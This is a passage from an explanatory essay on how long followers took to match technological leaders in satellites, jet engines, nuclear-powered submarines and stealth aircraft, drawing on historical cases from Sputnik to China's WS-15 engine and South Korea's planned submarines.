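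Some writers have suspected that Eisenhower deliberately let the Soviet Union launch first so that it would establish the right to fly satellites over other countries. The Space Review rejects this, and few historians accept it, because direct evidence is lacking.

### Could the United States have been first?

Eberhard Rees, a senior member of von Braun's team, said that the Americans could have beaten the Soviet Union "easy by half a year or so." The Army's engineers had an interest in saying this, and Rosen's eighteen months show how optimistic such promises could be. The Army also needed more than a rocket. In 1958 it used the Navy's tracking network, whose main stations were ready only at the end of summer 1957, and a cosmic-ray detector that its designer had built to fit either the Army's or the Navy's rocket.

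Still, the Army had evidence that the Navy lacked, because its rocket had flown well four months before the Army's promised date for a satellite. A simple satellite with a radio transmitter would also not have needed the whole tracking network, since amateur radio operators picked up Sputnik 1 within hours. The Army could therefore plausibly have reached orbit in the first half of 1957, though an early launch could have failed, as many rockets of the time did.

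The Jupiter-C flight also helped to produce Sputnik. News of it leaked and reached Sergei Korolev, the chief designer of the R-7 missile, as a report of a failed satellite launch. He was then working on Object D, a scientific satellite of about 1.3 tonnes that had fallen behind schedule. In *Proposals of First Launches of Artificial Earth Satellites*, Korolev (1957) told the Soviet government that the Americans had secretly tried to reach orbit and were about to try again. He asked to launch two much simpler satellites first. The government agreed in February 1957, and the first of the two became Sputnik 1.

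Korolev could not launch anything until the R-7 worked. After its first success, on 21 August, he told officials that he needed six weeks to two months to prepare a satellite, according to The Space Review, and he took 44 days. If the Army had reached orbit in January 1957, and the R-7 had been ready no sooner, the Soviet Union would have followed about nine months later. Whichever country went first, the other could match it quickly because both had nearly finished the necessary rocket for military reasons. As with the intercontinental missiles, the lag depended mostly on how close the follower already was.

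### Six years to match Soviet lifting power

The Americans were much further behind in the weight they could lift.

| Satellite | Launch date | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| Sputnik 1 | 4 October 1957 | 84 kg |
| Sputnik 2 | 3 November 1957 | 508 kg |
| Explorer 1 | 31 January 1958 | 14 kg |
| Vanguard 1 | 17 March 1958 | 1.5 kg |
| Sputnik 3 | 15 May 1958 | 1,327 kg |

Sputnik 3, the delayed Object D, weighed 95 times as much as Explorer 1. This ratio understates the gap in launch capacity, because the R-7's empty main stage also went into orbit, and it weighed 7.7 tonnes according to Korolev's letter.

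Soviet engineers had sized the R-7 to carry a heavy early nuclear warhead. American designers shrank the Atlas missile once they expected lighter warheads, and the Redstone used to launch Explorer 1 was smaller still. In 1955 the US Air Force offered the Atlas as a satellite launcher, saying it could eventually lift thousands of pounds. The advisory committee shelved the idea because the rocket would not fly in the necessary form until early 1958 and the work would compete with the missile programme.

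The United States overtook the Soviet Union in lifting power on 29 January 1964, more than six years after Sputnik 1, when a Saturn I rocket put about 17 tonnes into orbit, including its own spent upper stage. Von Braun's team had prepared Explorer 1 in 84 days with a rocket they already had, but they needed almost five and a half years to develop the Saturn I after the government approved it in August 1958.

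The 119 days cover only the time to a first American satellite, while the six years cover the time the United States took to match the Soviet Union and move slightly ahead. But matching even one heavy Soviet satellite took the Americans years. The capsule in which John Glenn orbited the Earth in February 1962 weighed about 1,350 kilograms, roughly as much as Sputnik 3, which had flown almost four years earlier. By 1962, Soviet crew capsules weighed 4.7 tonnes.

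### The first people in space

The Soviet Union beat the United States by 23 days in putting a person in space and by ten months in putting one in orbit. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April 1961. Alan Shepard reached space on 5 May, but his fifteen-minute flight was suborbital because his Redstone rocket was too weak to put the capsule into orbit. John Glenn made the first American orbital flight on 20 February 1962, on an Atlas rocket. Shepard might have reached space before Gagarin if NASA had not added an extra uncrewed test flight in March 1961.

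China, the third country to launch an astronaut, took far longer. Its first, Yang Liwei, flew on 15 October 2003, more than 42 years after Gagarin. China had approved the programme that carried him only in 1992, so the work took about eleven years. Other countries with capable rocket engineers had less reason to try, because their astronauts could fly as guests on American or Soviet spacecraft.

### Later satellite powers

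After the United States, almost eight years passed before a third country launched a satellite on its own rocket.

| Country | First satellite on its own rocket | Time after Sputnik 1 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 26 November 1965 | 8 years |
| Japan | 11 February 1970 | 12 years |
| China | 24 April 1970 | 13 years |
| United Kingdom | 28 October 1971 | 14 years |
| India | 18 July 1980 | 23 years |
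| Israel | 19 September 1988 | 31 years |
| Iran | 2 February 2009 | 51 years |
| North Korea | 12 December 2012 | 55 years |

All of these countries knew from 1957 that a satellite was possible, so that knowledge cannot explain why some took six times as long as others. Existing missile work explains part of the difference. France's launcher grew out of test rockets for its nuclear missiles, and the Chinese and Israeli launchers were also closely related to missiles. Japan is an exception. University researchers there built a small solid-fuel rocket that put a 24-kilogram satellite into orbit on the fifth attempt.

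Demand for new launchers mattered too, because a country that wanted a satellite could ask the United States to launch it. Canada did so in 1962, three years before France reached orbit with its own rocket. Britain eventually did the same, cancelling its satellite launcher, Black Arrow, in July 1971 because American rockets were cheaper. Engineers still launched the last Black Arrow that October, and it became the first British rocket to put a satellite into orbit.

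## Why are jet engines still hard to match when they were invented twice?

Britain and Germany each ran a jet engine on a test stand in 1937. China has built jet engines since the 1950s, but its best fighter did not begin to enter service with a Chinese engine as powerful as its American rival's until 2026. China's new airliner still flies on imported engines. Several countries were able to build a first jet engine at about the same time, as with the first satellite. A durable and efficient engine is much harder to copy, because engineers who take a rival's engine apart can see the finished parts but not how the rival made them.

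### Two inventors

A jet engine compresses air and burns fuel in it. The hot gas spins a turbine, which drives the compressor, and then rushes out of the back, pushing the aircraft forward. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer in his twenties, applied for a patent on such an engine in January 1930. France had granted a similar patent years earlier, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost*. But nobody could have built the French design at the time. Whittle first ran an engine on 12 April 1937.

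Hans von Ohain, a German physics student, began thinking about jet propulsion in the autumn of 1933. He paid a mechanic to build a model, which soon burned out because its metals could not take the heat. The aircraft manufacturer Ernst Heinkel then hired him, and in September 1937 he ran an engine on hydrogen, which is easier to burn than the liquid fuel an aircraft carries. Most accounts put Whittle's first run five months earlier, but Flight Journal dates both men's first runs to April 1937.

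Germany was the first to fly a jet, the Heinkel He 178, on 27 August 1939. The British Gloster E.28/39 followed almost 21 months later, on 15 May 1941. The gap had closed by the time jets reached combat units, with the German Messerschmitt Me 262 and the British Gloster Meteor both entering service in the summer of 1944.

Historians disagree about how much von Ohain knew of Whittle's work. Whittle's patent was not secret, and by some accounts von Ohain read and criticised it before building his engine. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Converging Paths of Whittle and von Ohain* (2006) calls them independent inventors, and von Ohain said that in 1933 he did not know how many people had already had the same thought. He may have had the idea before he read the patent. The patent could not have shown him that the engine would work, because nobody had run one. The British could learn even less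 from the Germans, because Heinkel developed the He 178 privately and kept it fairly secret. By the late 1930s, six teams in Germany, Britain and Hungary were working on jet engines.

### Engines given and sold

Britain gave the United States its first jet engine in the autumn of 1941, when it flew one of Whittle's engines across the Atlantic and sent the plans for an improved version. General Electric ran an engine based on those plans on 18 April 1942, five years after Whittle first ran his engine but only about half a year after the delivery.

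The Soviet Union began with copies of captured German engines, which wore out quickly, partly because wartime Germany had been short of the rare metals they needed. In 1946 the British government allowed Rolls-Royce to sell the Soviet Union the Nene, the most powerful jet engine in the world when it first ran in 1944. Soviet engineers copied it and then developed it further. The MiG-15 fighter first flew on 30 December 1947 and went into production with copies of the Nene. In the Korean War it outclassed the straight-winged jets it met. For a few years the Soviet Union benefited more from the Nene than Britain, which had made little use of it in its own aircraft.

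Soviet engineers had more trouble with a second Rolls-Royce engine, the Derwent V, which they bought in 1947. They redrew it in metric units and analysed its materials fairly quickly. Replacing the British alloy that withstood the heat of the turbine was harder. The Soviet substitute was as strong at high temperature, but it crept, or slowly stretched under load. Engineers were testing the first copy by the end of 1947, and uneven burning soon cracked its combustion chambers. The Soviet Union still built more than 800 copies.

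### Why a sample is not enough

The turbine limits an engine's performance. The hotter the gas that reaches it, the more thrust an engine of a given size can produce. In a modern fighter engine, that gas is hotter than the melting point of the turbine blades, and each blade also has to withstand a pull of several tonnes as it spins. Engine makers keep the blades intact by casting narrow channels inside them for cooling air and coating them with a thin layer of ceramic.

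They also change the structure of the metal. Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, and when it is hot and under load it tends to fail along the boundaries between them. A foundry can avoid these boundaries by cooling the molten alloy slowly from one end, so that the whole blade solidifies as a single crystal.

A rival with one of these blades can measure its shape and analyse its alloy, but can't easily work out how fast the foundry cooled the metal, what the mould was made of, or which flaws the inspectors rejected. Much of this process knowledge is tacit. Small mistakes in any of these steps can leave a stray crystal or a weak patch of coating, which may cause trouble only after hundreds of hours of flying. A factory also has to get thousands of blades right. The EurAsian Times quotes Abraham Abrams, who wrote a book on China's J-20 stealth fighter, as saying that the single-crystal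 blades in the jet's new engine proved particularly difficult to mass-produce.

Jet engines must be extremely reliable. According to The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), a 0.1% probability of engine failure is unacceptable in a fighter with only one engine. If that were the risk on each flight, 100 such fighters each flying 200 times a year would have about 20 engine failures a year, any of which could destroy the aircraft. Even experienced manufacturers make mistakes. In 2023 the American company Pratt & Whitney disclosed a manufacturing defect that forced airlines to have hundreds of engines inspected, which will take years.

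Engine life is therefore a better test of a follower than maximum thrust. Engineers can often get more thrust by running an engine hotter, but this wears out its blades sooner. In *Powering Proliferation*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues estimate that Chinese jet engines last at most a quarter as long as Western ones. An air force using them would need at least four times as many engines for the same amount of flying. The estimate dates from about 2022. GE Aerospace helped fund the brief, which suggests investment in American engines that would benefit the company.

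### A licence that took 37 years to use

China's experience with the Rolls-Royce Spey shows how little of the ability to build an engine a willing seller can transfer. The Spey is a turbofan, a jet engine with a large fan that sends some of the air around the hot core, which saves fuel. In 1976, according to Holderness and colleagues, Rolls-Royce sold China the rights and machinery to make it. Chinese production was expected to start in about ten years, but the line did not produce homegrown engines until 2013.

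Britain kept allowing exports of Spey components for a time after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, so the Western arms embargoes that followed do not explain the delay very well. These imports may even have made it less urgent for Chinese factories to make their own parts.

Chinese intelligence officer Xu Yanjun also sought out experts at Western aerospace companies to get manufacturing data and have them talk to Chinese engineers. The talks suggest that documents alone were not enough. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote former US defense secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors on tacit knowledge: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Holderness and colleagues conclude that China had not managed to turn the stolen information into engines of its own. Chinese factories also depended on imported machine tools, including five-axis machines used to shape complicated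 components.

Gilli and Gilli argue that modern weapons are too complex to imitate easily. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that they say little about the arms trade, and that governments would not need export controls or treaties against proliferation if difficulty alone kept technology from spreading. The sale of the Nene supports this objection, since it gave the Soviet Union a first-rate engine within about two years. China's longer delay after the Spey sale supports Gilli and Gilli. Engines had become more complex between the two sales, but the buyers also differed. The Soviet Union of 1946 had its own jet engineers and a large metals industry, whereas China in 1976 was emerging from the Cultural Revolution. Two cases can't show how much of China's longer delay came from the engine and how much from the buyer.

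### China's fighter engines

In the 1990s China turned to Russia, which needed the money. Russia licensed it to build the Su-27 fighter and supplied assembly lines and advisers. Chinese engineers then developed their own turbofan, the WS-10. Holderness and colleagues say the engineers reverse-engineered it from the Su-27's technology, while other accounts trace it to the CFM56, an airliner engine. Chinese media reported 266 WS-10s built from 2010 to 2012. But China was still buying Russian AL-31F engines, and purchases rose from 4 in 2001 to 45 a year by 2011.

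The J-20 stealth fighter first flew with AL-31 engines and then with WS-10s. Its designers intended it for a more powerful engine, the WS-15, which China began developing in the 1990s. TWZ's *Our Best Look Yet At China’s J-20A Fighter With WS-15 Engines* says a J-20 had reportedly flown with one WS-15 by early 2022 and with two by June 2023. Army Recognition's *China’s J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* reported that in January 2026 the manufacturer published pictures of a newly built J-20 whose exhausts matched the WS-15. 19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines* describes the aircraft as entering service with the WS-15 in 2026, though the engine's reliability is still unproven.

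Prototypes of China's WS-15 produce at least 36,000 pounds of thrust, according to published figures, and the goal is 40,000. The F119, which powers the American F-22 stealth fighter, produces about 35,000. China has not released independent figures for the WS-15's engine life or fuel use.

TWZ said in 2024 that Chinese engines already powered all the main types of Chinese combat aircraft, but the switch was not complete. In 2025 Chinese state television showed a new J-15T, a carrier-based fighter, with AL-31Fs. Photographs from the 2026 Zhuhai air show suggest that the J-15T has begun to use WS-10s, according to UA.News' *China reportedly begins equipping carrier-based fighters with domestic engines*. Engines on carriers have to survive catapult launches, hard landings and salty air, which may be why the J-15T switched later than other fighters.

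### The airliner engine

Airlines have stricter requirements for engines than air forces do. They need engines that burn little fuel and run safely for long periods between overhauls. Air forces use engines less, service them more often and can accept some risk of failure, according to the aviation analyst Li Hanming, quoted in Dân trí's *Lo rủi ro từ nước ngoài, Trung Quốc tăng tốc chế tạo*, a Vietnamese report from January 2026.

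The C919, China's single-aisle competitor to the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737, has carried passengers since May 2023. It uses the LEAP-1C engine, made by a joint venture of GE Aerospace and the French company Safran. In May 2025 the United States suspended exports of the engine during a trade dispute. It lifted the ban within weeks, but Comac, the C919's maker, delivered only 15 aircraft that year against an original target of 75, according to Liu (2026) in *China must solve its jet engine puzzle to challenge Airbus, Boeing*. VietTimes' *Trung Quốc sắp đưa động cơ phản lực nội địa lên C919* reported that supplies remained tight in 2026 and that Comac had delivered 12 more aircraft by late November.

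China began work on a replacement, the CJ-1000A, in 2007 and first ran it in May 2018. By late November 2026 the engine had completed most of the tests that China's aviation regulator requires, many of them on the ground, and approval was likely in 2027 or 2028, according to HK01's *C919國產引擎據報適航取證收尾 長江-1000A油耗較進口降7%*. The headline's 7% fuel saving over the LEAP-1C is a design target, not a result from airline service.

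Even after regulators approve the engine, Comac will have to test the C919 again with it, including the loads on its structure and the airflow over its wings, because regulators treat a new engine as a major design change. Liu expects commercial use in 2030 at the earliest, 23 years after the project began. Zhang Yanzhong, a leading figure in China's airliner programme, has asked the public for patience because engines take about 20 years to develop and mature.

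### Having an engine and having the best one

| Milestone | Leader | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First engine run | Britain, April 1937 | Germany, September 1937 | 5 months |
| First jet flight | Germany, August 1939 | Britain, May 1941 | 21 months |
| First jet engine built in the follower's country | Britain, April 1937 | United States, April 1942 | 5 years |
| First jet engine built in the follower's country | Britain, April 1937 | China, 1950s | About two decades |
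| Stealth fighter in service with an engine of about 35,000 pounds of thrust or more | United States, 2005 | China, 2026 | About 20 years |
| LEAP-class airliner engine, first run | GE and Safran, September 2013 | China, May 2018 | Under 5 years |
| LEAP-class airliner engine, in airline service | GE and Safran, 2016 | China, 2030 at the earliest | At least 14 years, still open |

The second country to have a jet engine got it five months after the first, and the second to fly one did so 21 months after the first, but parity took decades. Holderness and colleagues estimate that China has historically lagged Western makers by roughly 30 years in jet engines and closer to 15 in ships' turbines, which use similar but simpler technology. The 20-year lag for the WS-15 is in thrust only, and it may prove longer once engine life is known.

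The leader also keeps improving its engines while the follower tries to catch up. The United States put the F-35 fighter into service in 2015 with a successor to the F119 that produces about 43,000 pounds of thrust. China took about 20 years to match the F119's thrust, and by then the United States had been using the more powerful engine for a decade.

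## How long did nuclear-powered submarines take to copy?

The Soviet submarine K-3 first moved under nuclear power on 4 July 1958, 41 months after the American USS *Nautilus*. As with jet engines, parity took much longer. The Soviet Union needed about two more decades to build nuclear submarines that the US Navy found hard to hear.

A nuclear-powered submarine uses a reactor to make steam, which drives turbines that turn the propeller. The reactor needs no air, so the submarine can stay underwater for weeks. A diesel submarine has to come up regularly to run the engines that recharge its batteries, which gives its pursuers a chance to find it.

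### From *Nautilus* to K-3

Westinghouse's Bettis laboratory took on the design of a submarine reactor on 31 December 1947, according to *SSN 571 (Nautilus)*, a history of the vessel. Hyman Rickover, the naval officer who ran the programme, wanted the submarine at sea by 1 January 1955 and missed his target by 16 days. *Nautilus* was commissioned on 30 September 1954, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Nautilus IV (SSN-571)*, but stayed at the dock for more construction and testing until 17 January 1955. Counting the American lead from the commissioning would start it three and a half months before the submarine left the dock.

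In exercises that year, *Nautilus* ran at 24 knots and made simulated attacks on 16 ships. It could outrun the homing torpedoes of the time, which were designed to catch diesel submarines moving at 8 knots or less. Much of what the US Navy had learned about hunting submarines since 1945 did not work against it.

Stalin ordered a Soviet nuclear submarine in September 1952, three months after the United States laid the keel of *Nautilus*. He gave the work to the organisation that had built the Soviet atomic bomb. The physicist Anatoly Alexandrov directed the science, Nikolai Dollezhal designed the reactor and Vladimir Peregudov designed the submarine, K-3. The project was so secret that they did not consult the navy, and they planned K-3 around one enormous nuclear torpedo for attacking ports. When naval officers saw the plans in 1954, they objected, and the designers switched to ordinary torpedoes.

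Both countries built a full reactor on land before they sent one to sea. The American one started up in Idaho in 1953 and the Soviet one at Obninsk, near Moscow, in 1956. K-3's crew trained on the Obninsk reactor. The submarine's second-in-command, Lev Zhiltsov, took up his post in 1954, four years before it sailed.

The Soviet programme began almost five years after the American one and took 70 months, compared with about 84 for the Americans. The Soviets closed about 15 months of the gap, even though they took longer to build the submarine itself. They knew from the start that the Americans considered a submarine reactor practical enough to build a submarine around.

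The Soviet Navy's rush to build nuclear submarines made the early ones dangerous. The steam generators, in which hot water from the reactor boils the water for the turbines, leaked on many of them. In 1961 the reactor on K-19, a missile submarine with the same type of power plant, lost its cooling, and eight of the men who repaired it died of radiation sickness within weeks. A reactor accident on K-27 killed nine in 1968. Fire killed 39 men on K-3 in 1967, and K-8 sank in the Bay of Biscay after a fire in 1970.

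The United States lost two nuclear submarines in the same period, *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968, with everyone on board. So a sinking alone is weak evidence of which country had the better technology. But the US Navy had no reactor accident like those on K-19 and K-27.

### Why a hull at sea proves little

A nuclear submarine works well only if its parts work together. The reactor and its shielding have to fit inside a narrow hull, and the steam plant has to run for months without deliveries of spare parts. The crew has to know how to handle faults in both, and the shipyard has to weld a hull that can survive at depth. A change to any of these can force changes to the others.

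The American *Thresher*, for example, entered service in 1961 with most of its machinery mounted on a flexible raft to keep vibration from reaching the hull and then the sea. The raft needed a bigger hull, and because *Thresher* had the same reactor as the earlier *Skipjack* class, it was a few knots slower. Pipes carrying high-pressure sea water also had to bend with the raft, which made them difficult and expensive to engineer.

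A well-designed submarine could still be noisy if it was poorly built. USS *Gurnard*, a later *Sturgeon*-class submarine, was surprisingly noisy, though investigators found nothing wrong with its design. The noise came from many small imperfections in suppliers' equipment that the yard had not checked well enough. The US Navy solved the problem with strict, costly quality control. The Soviet Navy had more trouble getting such quality control from its shipyards, which belonged to separate, powerful ministries.

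Foreign observers can see a submarine's hull but not most of this work. North Korea is building an 8,700-ton submarine that it calls nuclear-powered. In December 2026, South Korean military intelligence said the exterior was in its final stage of construction but that it could not tell whether there was a working reactor inside, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's first nuclear-powered submarine in final construction stage, Seoul says* (2026). Shin Jong-woo, a South Korean analyst, expected reactor tests soon and thought the submarine might be operational around mid-2027. He also said there was too little evidence to tell whether Russia had supplied technology.

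The Soviet Union caught up on speed with its first nuclear submarine, K-3, but remained far behind in reducing noise. K-3 could reach about 30 knots under water, faster than *Nautilus*, and the Soviet Union later built the fastest submarines in the world.

### The gap in noise

Sound travels much further than light or radar through sea water, so navies find submerged submarines mainly by listening. Early nuclear submarines, including *Nautilus*, were easy to hear because their pumps and gears ran all the time. A diesel submarine running on its batteries was much quieter.

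The United States took advantage of this with a network of seabed microphones called SOSUS. Engineers laid a test array off the Bahamas in 1951 and had arrays along both American coasts by 1958. By picking out the steady tones of rotating machinery, SOSUS could sometimes detect a submarine across a whole ocean. It could not locate the submarine precisely, so aircraft and other submarines then had to search the area. The United States could track many Soviet submarines this way, which partly neutralised them.

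*Thresher* was the first quiet nuclear submarine, and American designers based all later classes on it. The Soviet submarines that entered service in the same years were much louder. American naval experts kept predicting that the next Soviet class would be quiet, and as late as 1976 they were surprised at how loud the new Delta-class missile submarines were. The CIA had made the opposite mistake about the atomic bomb, which the Soviets built years sooner than the agency's analysts expected.

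The Victor III class, which appeared in 1978, 17 years after *Thresher*, was probably the first Soviet class with machinery rafts. The US Navy did not recognise how much quieter these submarines were until 1981. Its chief, Admiral James Watkins, later told Congress that the navy had misjudged their noise and that they were "very hard to find."

The Akula class followed in 1984. It was about as quiet as the American *Sturgeon* class of 1967 and the early *Los Angeles* class of 1976, but louder than the newest *Los Angeles* submarines.

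| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First submarine under way on nuclear power | January 1955 | July 1958 | 41 months |
| First submarine with its machinery on a raft | 1961 | 1978, probably | About 17 years |
| Noise level of the early *Los Angeles* class | 1976 | 1984 | About 8 years |

The Soviet lag in quieting submarines was shrinking by the 1980s, but these figures are approximate. Both navies kept their noise measurements secret, so the dates depend largely on what American admirals told Congress while asking for money for a new, quieter submarine. The Akula was also the best of the Soviet fleet, and Soviet missile submarines were still louder at the end of the Cold War.

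### What spies and a milling machine contributed

Many accounts attribute the quieter Soviet submarines to two leaks from the West. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling secret codes to the Soviet Union in late 1967 and later ran a spy ring until his arrest in 1985. The Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter propellers, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the control equipment. The sale broke the rules of CoCom, the committee through which Western countries coordinated their export controls.

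*Innovation in the U.S. Navy's Silent Cold War Struggle with Soviet Submarine*, a review published by the Naval Submarine League, describes both as major blows to American efforts against Soviet submarines. They may have been, but neither explains the whole change.

Walker's material helped the Soviet Navy understand how easily the Americans could find its submarines. According to The National Interest's *Russia's Victor III*, some in the US Navy supposedly called the Victor III class the "Walker submarines", but the connection was assumed. Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary when Walker was arrested, said the spying had given Moscow access to data on weapons and sensors and to naval tactics. This information about how Americans hunted submarines gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to build quieter ones, but it didn't explain how to make quiet pumps and gears.

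The dates do not settle whether Walker's spying led the Soviets to build quieter submarines. The Victor III appeared about a decade after he began spying, roughly the time a navy needs to design and build a new class. But the loud Delta submarines that surprised the Americans in 1976 were built in the same decade, so the warning from his spying did not make every new Soviet class quieter.

The Toshiba sale came too late to have made the first Victor III's turbines and pumps quieter. In October 1980 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, asked a Japanese trading company for a machine to make large propellers, and the submarine was already at sea by then. In 1984 Watkins testified that American sonar tuned to low frequencies had found Victor IIIs "every time", and he singled out propeller noise as something to pursue. The propeller was therefore still a weakness, which the Toshiba machines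 may have helped correct on the Akula.

Norwegian investigators later concluded that other Western companies had sold the Soviet Union comparable machines in the 1970s. If so, stopping the Toshiba sale might have delayed better propellers only briefly. The machines were useful because Soviet shipyards could by then build the rest of a quiet submarine. China's experience with the Rolls-Royce Spey engine suggests that the machines would have been much less useful to a country without that ability.

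### Allies and latecomers

Six countries have deployed nuclear-powered submarines. The United States and the Soviet Union were first, followed by Britain in 1963, France in 1971, China in 1974 and India in 2016.

Britain had been working on its own reactor, but a 1958 agreement with the United States let it buy a complete American one, the type used in *Skipjack*-class submarines. Britain put the reactor in a British hull, and HMS *Dreadnought* entered service in 1963. HMS *Valiant*, with a British-built reactor, followed in 1966. By then British engineers and crews had learned from a working American plant.

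France got much less help. In the mid-1950s it began work on a reactor that used natural uranium, but the reactor proved too bulky for a submarine and France abandoned the project. The United States agreed in 1959 to sell France enriched uranium for a reactor on land, but not a submarine reactor. French engineers ran the land reactor in 1964, and *Le Redoutable* entered service seven years later.

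China began its nuclear submarine programme in 1958. The Soviet Union refused to help, and China suspended most of the work in the early 1960s, when money was short and the atomic bomb took priority. Work resumed in 1965, and the first submarine entered service in 1974. India leased a Soviet nuclear submarine for three years from the late 1980s to train crews and had Russian help with its own reactor, but its first home-built nuclear submarine, *Arihant*, entered service only in 2016.

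Brazil's nuclear submarine programme is 47 years old and has not yet produced a submarine. Correio Braziliense's *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão* (2026) reports that the country has uranium, can enrich it and has had nearly all the necessary technology for some years. Technicians are still assembling the prototype reactor on land. France is helping with the hull, but Brazil is developing its own reactor.

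Brazil's defence ministry moved delivery of the country's first nuclear-powered submarine from 2034 to 2038 because of unreliable funding, according to *Бразилия откладывает спуск на воду первой АПЛ, как минимум, до 2038 года*, a report from the Russian arms-trade research centre ЦАМТО. The original date was 2025. Petrov (2026), in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*, reports that the navy says it needs another $194 million a year. Lack of money explains much of the delay, so Brazil's 47 years are a poor measure of how difficult the technology is.

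Australia has chosen to receive complete submarines. *AUKUS Ministers Commit to 2027 Sub Base* (gCaptain, 2026) reports that it plans to take over three American Virginia-class submarines already in service under AUKUS, its 2021 agreement with Britain and the United States. It will later operate a new class designed with Britain. *Pentagon announces first US submarine joining Submarine Rotational Force-West* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has named USS *Colorado* as the first American submarine to join a rotating force in Western Australia.

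The first transfer is due in 2032, but it depends on how many submarines the United States can spare. American yards complete about 1.1 Virginia-class submarines a year, but the United States previously said it needed 2.3 to meet its commitment, according to HeadTopics' *US Virginia-class submarine production stays at 1.1 per year despite AUKUS claims*. Australia's defence minister says production is increasing.

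South Korea approved its own nuclear submarine programme in November 2026 and plans to start work in 2027. It wants the first submarine in service in the late 2030s, with a reactor that runs on low-enriched uranium. But talks with the United States about fuel have been stalled since June, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea fast-tracks nuclear submarine project*. The Korea Times' *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (2026) reports that Seoul hopes for a separate military agreement like Australia's, and that members of Congress may scrutinise it closely.

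| Country | Work began | First submarine at sea or in service | Duration | Main outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1947 | 1955 | 7 years | None |
| Soviet Union | 1952 | 1958 | 6 years | None known with the reactor |
| United Kingdom | 1958 (American agreement) | 1963 | 5 years | Complete American reactor |
| France | Mid-1950s | 1971 | About 16 years | American fuel for a reactor on land |
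| China | 1958 | 1974 | 16 years, with a pause | Very little |
| India | 1970s or 1980s | 2016 | More than 30 years | Leased submarines, Russian advice |
| Brazil | 1979 | 2038 (planned) | 59 years | French hull technology |
| Australia | 2021 | 2032 (planned) | 11 years | Complete American submarines |
| South Korea | 2027 (planned) | Late 2030s (planned) | Over 10 years | American fuel, not yet agreed |

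Britain's programme was the fastest, but the Soviet Union took only about a year longer, with no known help on its reactor. India and Brazil had long delays despite partial help. They also had less money and less experience of building submarines, so we cannot tell from the table how much longer they would have taken alone. France and China took about the same time despite very different access to American fuel.

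The best guide to how long South Korea will take may be its own 3,000-ton diesel submarine, which its shipyards designed and built in about nine years. A South Korean procurement official expects the nuclear submarine, at about 8,000 tons, to take somewhat longer.

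## Why did no rival field a stealth aircraft for three decades?

The United States put the F-117, the first stealth combat aircraft, into service in October 1983. China became the first rival to field a stealth aircraft when it commissioned its J-20 fighter in 2017. Stealth aircraft are designed to be hard to detect by radar, and a rival can respond by building its own or by getting better at detecting them. For about fifteen years the Soviet Union, Russia and China mostly worked on detecting them. Once China set out to build its own, it took about twenty years.

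### How long the lead lasted

The American company Lockheed first flew a small stealth test aircraft, Have Blue, on 1 December 1977 and the F-117 on 18 June 1981. The Pentagon did not show the F-117 to the public until November 1988. Russia flew the first prototype of its Su-57 fighter on 29 January 2010, and China flew the J-20 on 11 January 2011. Although Russia flew first, its fighter entered service about three years after China's, when the Russian air force received its first production Su-57 in December 2020.

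| Milestone | United States | First rival | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight of a stealth aircraft | Have Blue, December 1977 | Su-57 prototype, January 2010 | 32 years |
| First flight of a combat type | F-117, June 1981 | Su-57 prototype, January 2010 | 28½ years |
| First combat type in service | F-117, October 1983 | J-20, 2017 | 34 years |
| Public disclosure to a rival's first flight | F-117, November 1988 | Su-57 prototype, January 2010 | 21 years |
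| Stealth fighter for air combat in service | F-22, December 2005 | J-20, 2017 | 12 years |
| Stealth bomber in service | B-2, December 1993 | None | More than 32 years, still open |

Andrea and Mauro Gilli, writing in The Diplomat, date the F-117's entry into service to 1987, which would shorten the lag between it and the J-20 from 34 years to 30. The 12-year lag from the F-22 to the J-20 is between the most similar aircraft, since both are built mainly to fight other aircraft, while the F-117 attacked targets on the ground, usually at night.

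### A Soviet theory and an American aircraft

A radar sends out a signal and picks up the echo. The signal weakens with the square of the distance on the way out and again on the way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power. The range at which a radar can detect an aircraft is therefore proportional to *σ*^(1/4), where *σ* is the aircraft's radar cross section, a measure of how strongly it reflects. Suppose a radar can detect an ordinary aircraft at 200 kilometres. Halving the cross section reduces the range only to 168 kilometres, but cutting the cross section to a thousandth reduces the range to 36 kilometres.

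According to Brow, most designers in the early 1970s thought large reductions in radar signature were impossible and small ones were not worth the trouble. But the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published a method in 1962 for calculating how an object's edges scatter radio waves. The Soviet authorities let him publish it, so they presumably saw no military use for it. American intelligence translated his work in 1971, and it was central to Lockheed's bid to build Have Blue.

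Ufimtsev's theory helped engineers predict the radar echo from a given shape, but they still had to find a shape with a tiny echo and make it fly. In 1974 Lockheed's engineers began working on an aircraft made of flat, angled panels, using a computer program to calculate its radar cross section. The shape was aerodynamically poor, and Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, who had led the company's advanced projects division, thought it would never fly. Onboard computers kept it in the air by constantly making tiny corrections. Gilli and Gilli trace that software to more than twenty years of work on computer-assisted flight control, and say that without it the F-117 "could not even taxi straight."

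Soviet engineers could read Ufimtsev's theory nine years before the Americans translated it, but they did not know that anyone could turn it into a useful aircraft, or what that aircraft would look like.

### Secrecy, collapse and cost

Lockheed's early stealth work was not secret, because nobody knew whether it would matter. The government classified it heavily after awarding the contract for a test aircraft in April 1976. Alan Brown, one of Lockheed's designers, later explained that secrecy also kept rivals from learning that someone had solved the problem.

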